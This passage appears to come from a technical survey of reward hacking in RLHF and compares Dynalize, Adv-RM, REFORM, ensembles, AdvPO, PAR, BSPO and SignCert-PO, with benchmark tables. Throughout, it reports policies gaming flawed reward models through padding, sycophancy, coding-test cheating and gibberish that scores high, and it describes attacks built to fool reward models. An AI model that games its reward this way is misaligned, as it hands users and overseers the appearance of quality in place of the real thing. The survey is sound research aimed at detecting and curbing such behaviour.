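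A penalty that every attempt in a group triggers cancels out, so it has to be introduced while some attempts still avoid the behaviour. When 60% of attempts show the behaviour, the penalty still lowers their advantages by 0.2 and raises the others' by 0.3.

### What the penalties achieved

The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. "Late average" covers the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

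| Task and method | Peak | Late average | Step 200 | Reward model's score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced better responses by both benchmarks, although the reward model scored them lower. Its late average beat the best checkpoint of the uncorrected run, so slower learning can't explain the improvement, and stopping that run early would not have matched it. Dynalize reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it. MindEval scores fell 0.12 points from their peak, compared with 0.32 without penalties, and EQ-Bench scores fell 1.6 points, compared with 4.1.

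About half of the MindEval gain came from one of the five aspects, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic phrasing. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, which is unsurprising because the penalties target similar faults. The other four aspects improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, which is better evidence that the counselling itself improved.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and scored the conversations, so its scores might have favoured a policy trained on its own criticisms. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the same conversations. The late gain was 0.46 points on Kimi-K3's scores and 0.64 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, compared with 0.45 on GLM 5.2's. This largely rules out that bias as the source of the gain in counselling, but they did not repeat the check for the stories.

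All three judges are language models, and clinicians may disagree with them. Pombal and colleagues compared MindEval's original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four psychologists by asking which of two models had handled the same patient better. The judge agreed with the psychologists' average ratings in 67% of comparisons, while pairs of psychologists agreed with each other in 53% to 76%. That judge therefore did about as well as another psychologist would have, but psychologists' ratings are a noisy standard. Nobody has repeated the comparison for GLM 5.2.

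It's also unclear how much of the gain needed penalties that change over time. More than half of the 20 counselling penalties penalise long replies, and in the published examples Dynalize's replies are usually much shorter. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with uncorrected training, so a plain length penalty or a fixed list of writing rules might have produced part of the gain. Two of the penalties also discourage hedged phrasing, so confidence would have been worth tracking here too, given the overconfidence that followed the token penalty.

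In a further, more realistic test, the policy held up to four turns of conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model's input included the earlier replies, so it could in principle penalise repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but stayed high with Dynalize.

Outsiders can't reproduce the counselling results, because the conversations and the reward model are private. Four of the five researchers work at Sword Health, where MindEval was developed, and three of them helped to write that benchmark. The creative-writing experiment is easier to check, since its prompts and reward model are public. Dynalize also adds computation to training. GLM 5.2 reads attempts only about 40 times in a run, but the judge has to check all 512 attempts at every step, or about 100,000 in total. Because Dynalize penalises only habits it has already detected,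 the policy always gets some reward for a new habit before the penalty is applied.

### Retraining the reward model on the exposed faults

A Dynalize run produces a list of faults and thousands of attempts that contain them. Baldo and colleagues used this material to debias the reward model for counselling. They built new preference pairs from attempts at the same prompt. The preferred attempt triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these corrective pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

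The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the original. When a fresh policy was trained on the new model alone, its MindEval score rose and then fell as before, while the reward model's score kept climbing. Dynalize, run with the new reward model, wrote 15 penalties, which the paper describes as mostly different from the original 20.

Some of the new faults look like overcorrections of the old ones. One new penalty covers curt sign-offs such as "Night.", and another covers replies that prescribe a detailed plan instead of exploring it with the patient. The old penalties mostly targeted padding and hedging, so the corrective pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity and directness too much, which would be a case of bias substitution.

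Other faults had appeared before. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists under the same title, and at least five more of the 15 faults closely resemble an old penalty. These include restating the patient's words at length and offering a menu of possible answers. So the policy found new weaknesses, but retraining had probably also failed to remove some old ones.

The choice of pairs may explain part of this failure. Baldo and colleagues did not restrict the pairs to those the original reward model had misranked. The preferred responses already had high scores, so the original model probably ranked many pairs correctly, and training on such pairs improves a reward model little.

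We can't tell from the test accuracy whether the old faults were gone. Measuring how often each reward model prefers attempts with the 20 original faults would be a more direct check, but Baldo and colleagues don't report this. They also don't say whether the second decline came later or was smaller than the first.

The corrective pairs came from the policy's own attempts, which should make them better material than artefacts chosen in advance, and they made up a third of the training data. If one round of debiasing fails under these conditions, developers shouldn't assume it will succeed elsewhere. But the test covers only one task and one round, so it doesn't show that debiasing is futile.

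Repeating the correction over several rounds seems to help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses, retrained the proxy reward model and trained the policy again. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

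In that experiment, training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the original model also worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy, because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover even with an improved reward model. However, the labels were correct by definition, since the gold model defined true quality. Baldo and colleagues had to infer theirs from a list of faults, and a reply with no listed fault isn't always the better one.

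### Looking for faults before policy training

Using a policy to expose a reward model's faults requires a training run. Two other methods search for faults before that run and keep only responses that the reward model appears to score wrongly.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to attack the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model for comparison, which can be as simple as the same model trained with its data in a different order. The attacker maximises

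Attack reward = target model's score − λ × second model's score

where λ is well above 1. The formula applies only if the target scores the response above its average for the starting model's answers to that prompt; otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. A response that one model rates highly and the other very poorly is probably unlike anything in the training data, and probably bad.

The attacks succeeded against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of the pairs they saw, human judges confirmed that the reward model had given the worse response the higher score.

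Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each attack with an ordinary response that scored above average and labelling the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks are too similar to one another.

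They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the repaired models. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Measured by a gold model, quality peaked only slightly higher but hardly declined afterwards. Training was also more stable than with RRM, the method that borrows answers from other prompts. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Unlike most debiasing work, this study tested the policy past the point where an uncorrected run declines, and the repair clearly delayed the decline.

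*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which searches for responses the reward model misjudges, one token at a time. It starts with a policy trained to write the preferred kind of response. At each position, it considers the five most likely tokens and chooses one that lowers the reward model's score, while also considering fluency. The result should be a good response with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses with high scores in the same way.

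In one example, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, while an answer that described possible attacks scored 2.08. REFORM runs this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps the variants that reverse the ranking, corrects their labels and retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses with added padding, odd capitals, repetition or misspellings. In the ACL 2026 version, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Responses produced with best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, as rated by Gemini.

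These policy results provide little evidence about over-optimisation. Best-of-16 shifts the output distribution by only about 1.8 nats, and the PPO runs used early stopping, which ends training before the stage at which quality would fall. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust in general.

### Do the findings conflict?

| | Source of the faults | Only pairs the old model misranked? | Pairs added | Rounds | Quality in extended training |
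|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues' retraining | The policy's own attempts | No | About 15,000 | 1 | Rose, then fell |
| Adv-RM | A policy trained to attack | Yes | About 1,000 a round | 2 | Improved for 2 to 3 times as many steps |
| REFORM | Token-by-token search | Yes | 4,253 or 7,390, by dataset | 1 | Not tested |

REFORM's results can't contradict the retraining test by Baldo and colleagues, because REFORM never reached the same level of optimisation. Adv-RM did, and it delayed the decline, whereas Baldo and colleagues found that a decline still came. These two findings would conflict only if retraining had brought no delay at all in counselling, and the published results don't settle whether it did.

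The methods also find different kinds of fault. Adv-RM finds strange text on which two reward models disagree. A bias towards "Okay" or towards asking several questions at once probably comes from the preference data, so two reward models trained on that data would share it and Adv-RM would miss it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they over-optimised an ordinary policy, its responses often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and were not necessarily worse than the starting model's. Dynalize's penalties mostly target minor quirks like these.

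Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, using Adv-RM as a baseline. For a second baseline, they retrained the reward model once on exploits found by a policy trained to hack it, then trained a new policy. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained on exploits |
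|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

Retraining on the exploits removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 79% of the increase in length, but only 46% of the increase in cheating. One round can therefore substantially reduce a known fault without eliminating it. But Beigi and colleagues chose these three faults in advance, so they couldn't tell from these figures whether the new policies had picked up others. In the counselling retraining test, by contrast, GLM 5.2 looked for any bad habit that the new reward model favoured. This probably explains much of the difference in tone between the two sets of results.

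A developer can both repair the reward model and penalise faults as they appear. Baldo and colleagues also tested this combination, and training with Dynalize and the retrained reward model scored higher on MindEval than training with the retrained reward model alone.

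## Penalising uncertain rewards and bounding high ones

Dynalize, Adv-RM and REFORM must find a fault before correcting it. Other methods look for signs that a score is unreliable, whatever the cause, and adjust it just before training computes the advantage. Ensembles lower a score when several reward models disagree on it. AdvPO lowers the scores of responses that look unlike the reward model's training data, and PAR limits how much a policy can gain from a very high score.

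### Charging for disagreement

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** the average score − λ × the variance of the scores.

The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with three reward models and λ = 0.5.

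| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Disputed | 4.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Padded | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The disputed response has a higher mean than the plain one, but the penalty for its variance of 1.5 lowers its score by 0.75 points, so the plain one ranks higher. The padded response loses almost nothing, because all three models score it too high by a similar amount. If these responses were attempts at the same prompt, the penalty would even raise the padded response's advantage (before division by the standard deviation) from +0.5 to +0.75, because lowering the disputed score lowers the group mean.

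Coste and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on identical data, varying only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-N runs up to N = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The mean rule still over-optimised with noisy labels.

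With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

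The choice between the rules depends on how far the developer distrusts the ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

Adjusted score = −β · log(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Otherwise, the variance penalty can be too harsh. If the disputed response's scores were three times as large (12, 3 and 7.5), the variance penalty would give it 0.75, which is below every member's score, while the full formula would give 4.09. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

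Hahami and colleagues suggest using the strength of the policy's KL penalty as β. With the KL penalty of 0.01 above, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in one of their PPO tests. Hahami and colleagues did not train any policies, so it is unclear whether such a large λ would work.

### Errors that all members share

In the gold-model design, a reward model's bias towards long answers counts as an error only if the gold model lacks that bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of the three tasks in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic about ensembles.

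They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out data. But on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, two reward models with separate pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

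Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-N summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries these ensembles chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the more cautious rules.

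However, PPO still exploited artefacts that the ensemble's members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

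These tests used the mean rule, so they don't directly show what a variance penalty would have done. It might have helped with lists, since only three of the five members produced a list rate of about 50% when used alone. It probably would have done little about the shorter summaries, which every member encouraged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

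Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response really were two points better. Extra members don't solve the problem either. When members' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging J members multiplies the error variance by

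1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

With ρ = 0.5, five ensemble members remove 40% of the variance, and an unlimited number would remove only 50%. However, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if the errors are unbiased, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the gold reward.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time under the mean rule and 10.8% under both the worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty, a difference well within the margin of error. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a real difference between the rules.

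### AdvPO: uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles take a lot of compute because every member has to score every attempt. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that takes less compute, a single reward model with three output heads, which also reduced over-optimisation under PPO. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which needs only one ordinary reward model.

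Like HARVE, AdvPO works on the reward model's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, e. It assumes that the features are sound but that the weights are uncertain, because they come from limited preference data. It summarises that data in a matrix:

M = cI + sum of e·eᵀ over every chosen and rejected response

Here c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new response's score is

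U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the degree of caution. Suppose there are two features, and M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the data contain much more evidence about the first feature. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has 0.5b.

A simple rule would subtract U from each score separately. AdvPO instead looks for the one set of weights, within the range the data allow, that is least favourable to the policy's responses as a whole. It also compares those responses with reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the policy maximises

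Average score − average reference score − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

where g is the difference between the average features of the two sets of responses. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response. If the policy writes one response with features (0, 1) and another with (0, −1), the simple rule penalises both. But any error in the second weight that overrates one of them underrates the other, so their uncertainties cancel in g.

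Calculating M requires the preference data used to train the reward model, so AdvPO can't be used with many downloaded models. It also can't detect a bias present throughout the dataset. If preferred answers are usually longer, the data contain plenty of evidence about length, so the method treats the extra reward for longer answers as well supported.

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter proxy and no KL penalty. On both dialogue and summarisation, ordinary PPO's gold score rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate also rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. The variance across three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap much less closely, and on summaries it tended to fall as the gap grew.

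They then trained on human preferences and compared the policies' responses to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarisation prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table uses the fuller results in the published version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, and leaves out ties.

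| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| Variance penalty, three 3B reward models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| Variance penalty, three 7B reward models | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its success on summaries came from the reference responses. When PPO also used them, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, and a 16-point lead on only 100 prompts could be due to chance.

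How Zhang and colleagues chose the final policies may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, and that checkpoint may already have been over-optimised. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. A fairer test would choose both checkpoints the same way.

### PAR: flattening the reward for high scores

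Preference as reward (PAR) doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a revision of a 2025 paper, compare each response's score with that of a reference response from the starting model:

Reward = σ(z), where z = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference. They average it over ten references by default, though a single reference works about as well.

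The incentive to raise the score further is the slope of this function, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It is largest at z = 0 and shrinks towards zero as σ(z) approaches 1.

| Lead over the reference, z | Reward | Slope | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the earlier example, attempts A to D scored 2, 4, 5 and 7, and six of D's points came from an artefact. If the reference scores 3, PAR changes their advantages (before division) from −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +2.5 to −0.45, +0.02, +0.17 and +0.27. The good attempt B is no longer discouraged, and D's advantage falls from five times C's to 1.6 times. But D, the worst attempt, still has the largest advantage. With a single reference, PAR never changes the order of the scores, so it has no effect on best-of-N.

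Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO for one epoch, using settings that kept the proxy reward rising. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They chose the best checkpoint using a different set of prompts, so the final policy can score higher on AlpacaEval than the best checkpoint.

| Treatment of the score | Best checkpoint | End of training |
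|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

PAR prevented a collapse but did not raise the peak. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, the uncorrected policy eventually produced nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The clipping limits probably failed because they moved with the running mean, so the policy could still gain more reward by raising its scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce the exploitation.

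ODIN also ended at 0%, with answers four times as long as the starting model's, although its reward model is designed to ignore length. After one epoch, rescaling by the minimum and maximum came closest to PAR. The gap in the table is 3.8 percentage points, smaller than the lead of at least five given in the paper's abstract. The difference became clearer over a second epoch, when PAR kept its win rate and the rescaling method did not. Fu and colleagues accept that a long enough run would exploit PAR too, but they think it gives developers longer to stop training before quality falls.

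The sigmoid also flattens rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's implied preference stopped matching the judge's verdicts once that preference passed about 0.8. At that point PAR's slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, still 64% of its maximum, so training still pushes the policy strongly towards higher reward-model scores.

GRPO can completely undo the flattening because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three attempts score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. PAR compresses their rewards to 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but GRPO converts these to advantages of −1.37, +0.36 and +1.00. Without PAR, the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

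In the GRPO experiment, PAR performed slightly better than the raw score late in training. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and suggest that this is because GRPO has no value model that extreme rewards could destabilise. Lacking a value model can't be a general safeguard, since the policy trained on medical rubrics over-optimised under GRPO.

### What each remedy assumes

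Ensembles work when errors make the reward models disagree, AdvPO works when errors come with unfamiliar features, and PAR works when errors produce extreme scores. A small bonus for bulleted lists may meet none of these conditions. If lists are common in the preference data, every reward model may learn the same half-point bonus, and AdvPO will treat it as well supported. The bonus is also too small for PAR to flatten, because near z = 0 it still adds about 0.12 to a reward that can't exceed 1.

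An unusually good answer can show the same warning signs as a bad one. The reward models in the ensemble may give it very different scores, it may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may earn a very high reward. The policy then learns less from it than it should.

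## Shrinking updates whose direction the reward model cannot support

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), which acts after training has compared the attempts at a prompt. Ensembles, AdvPO and PAR all act before this comparison. SignCert-PO leaves the scores unchanged but shrinks an attempt's advantage if a small change to the reward model would flip the advantage's sign. It needs only one finished reward model and the policy's current attempts, whereas AdvPO also needs the preference data.

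### Why a wrong sign does harm

In a small training step of size η, an attempt y with advantage A changes its own log-probability by roughly

Change in log π(y|x) ≈ η · A · ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²

The last factor is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the sign of A alone decides the direction. If the reward model gets only the size of A wrong, the policy changes in the right direction but too quickly or too slowly. If it gets the sign wrong, a bad response becomes more likely or a good one less likely. In the earlier example with four attempts, the artefact caused both kinds of sign error by making D, the worst attempt, more likely and B, a good one, less likely.

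Ono and colleagues assume that flipped signs often cause reward hacking. That is plausible, but errors in size matter too, because responses compete for probability. If a padded answer should get +0.1 but gets +2, its sign is right, yet training will favour it over an answer that correctly gets +1.

### The sign-preservation radius

As with HARVE and AdvPO, the starting point is the reward model's output head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features, r = w · h + b. SignCert-PO uses Dr. GRPO's advantage, the score minus the group mean, so the constant b cancels, leaving

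Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the average of the group's feature vectors. Now suppose the right weights are w + δ. The advantage changes by δ · (hⱼ − h̄). If δ has length ε, this change is at most ε · dⱼ, where dⱼ = ‖hⱼ − h̄‖ is the attempt's distance from the group mean in feature space. The smallest δ that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / dⱼ

This is the certified sign-preservation radius. No smaller change to the output head can flip the sign, but a smaller change spread over the whole reward model might.

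SignCert-PO then supposes that the head could be wrong by up to ε and gives each attempt its least favourable advantage within that range. For a positive advantage this is the lowest possible value, Aⱼ − ε · dⱼ, and for a negative one it is the highest, Aⱼ + ε · dⱼ. One formula covers both cases:

New advantage = Aⱼ · (1 − ε/Δⱼ)

With ε = 0.2 and a distance of 2, every advantage moves 0.4 towards zero, and past zero if it was smaller than that.

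| Original advantage | Radius | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.20 |
| +0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.20 |
| +0.02 | 0.01 | −19 | −0.38 |
| −0.02 | 0.01 | −19 | +0.38 |

The rule shrinks strong updates and reverses weak ones. Ono and colleagues describe attempts with unreliable signs as "effectively removed", but that is true only near a radius of ε. The reward model scores the last two attempts almost equally, yet the rule pushes them strongly in opposite directions, and each push is nearly twice as large as the one for the attempt that started at +0.6. The original signs of such attempts were close to random, so the reversed signs are probably wrong about as often, and these updates may mostly add noise. They may also slow optimisation of the proxy reward, since they push the policy towards slightly lower values of it. Clamping the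 result at zero would keep the shrinking and prevent the reversal.

### Setting epsilon from the batch

Feature scales differ between reward models, so no fixed ε suits them all. At each step, the algorithm sets ε to a chosen quantile, q, of the radii of all attempts in the batch. With q = 0.4, ε is just above the smallest 40% of the radii, and the algorithm reverses the updates for those attempts.

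This makes q easy to interpret but makes the correction relative, so the share of reversed updates stays at 40% whether the reward model is nearly useless or nearly perfect.

### One adversary for each attempt

Robust optimisation usually finds a single worst-case set of weights and applies it to everything, as AdvPO does. Ono and colleagues show that if this shared adversary minimises the policy's average score, the result is the ordinary update plus a penalty proportional to the length of the policy's average feature vector. The penalty pushes in the same direction for all attempts, so an attempt with a secure ranking gets no more protection than one with a doubtful ranking. Applying a shared adversary to the sum of the advantages has no effect, because a group's advantages add up to zero under any weights.

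Separate adversaries are more selective, but also more pessimistic. In AdvPO, if an error in one weight overrates one attempt and underrates another, the two effects can cancel. If both attempts have positive advantages, SignCert-PO shrinks both, as if the same weight were too high for one and too low for the other. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their version is more conservative and leave a less pessimistic one to future work.

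### BSPO: a penalty on unfamiliar tokens

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), one of the methods that Ono and colleagues compared with theirs, penalises individual tokens. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, on the view that a reward model is trustworthy only for text like the text it learned from. It works in three steps:

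1. The reward model keeps its original language-model output alongside the new score. It learns to predict the next token in the preference data while it learns to score responses.
2. During PPO training, this prediction serves as a check on each token the policy writes. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below a threshold, which Dai and colleagues set at 1 in 10,000.
3. PPO's value model learns a very low value, −15 in their experiments, for any position that follows an unsupported token. Other positions keep their usual targets.

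After "The capital of Australia is", for instance, "Canberra" would be supported and "galactic" would not. Choosing "galactic" leads to a position with a value of −15, so "galactic" gets a strongly negative advantage. The method doesn't directly penalise supported tokens, but a token that tends to lead to unsupported tokens also loses value.

Dai and colleagues checked the premise on responses collected during ordinary PPO training. They paired each response with one from the starting model and compared the proxy's preference with that of a gold model. Across three runs, the two preferences matched on 72% to 76% of pairs when the response contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when it contained any unsupported tokens.

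They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Alpaca, against proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the policy's score from the 8-billion-parameter gold model rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, while most of the rival methods over-optimised. In a separate test with no gold model, GPT-4o compared each policy with the starting model. BSPO's policy won 57.5% of comparisons halfway through training and 61.5% at the end, while PPO's won 50.8% and then 46.8%.

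BSPO assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar text. A padded answer made of ordinary sentences may contain no unsupported tokens, so a length bias learned from the preference data could remain. However, responses stayed moderate in length under BSPO, while they approached the maximum length under PPO and under an ensemble with a variance penalty, possibly because answers in the preference data rarely add another paragraph after a natural ending.

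### The head-to-head comparison

Ono and colleagues used the gold-model design on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The proxy was the same size as the policy, and training used eight attempts per prompt. The gold model was a Skywork reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the final policy's response to a reference response. The figures in the first two columns are averages of three runs, and most of the others come from a single run.

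| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 90.2 | 32.6 | 46.9 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
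| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 91.8 | 47.9 | 52.3 |

SignCert-PO leads in five of the six columns. Its largest gain over plain Dr. GRPO is 39 points, with Pythia 1B. Perfectly timed early stopping would have closed most of that gap, because the plain run reached 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0% late in training. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, plain training left the 1.5-billion-parameter policy worse than it started, while SignCert-PO improved it by ten points.

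The exception is summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where BSPO won by 12 points and SignCert-PO did no better than plain training. But BSPO finished below plain training in four of the six columns, which is hard to reconcile with the steady gains Dai and colleagues reported. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own versions, so some of the weak results may be due to the implementation. The ensemble's 6.1% is also suspiciously low, given how well ensembles did for Coste and colleagues. Replacing its 410-million-parameter members with 1-billion-parameter ones didn't help (5.9%).

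The ranking for Pythia 1B doesn't depend on the choice of gold model. With Gemma 3 27B as an independent judge, SignCert-PO's win rate was 43.7%, compared with 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for plain training. The gain from SignCert-PO was smaller at larger scales. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, trained once with each method against a 1-billion-parameter proxy, reached 89.0% with SignCert-PO and 87.3% without it.

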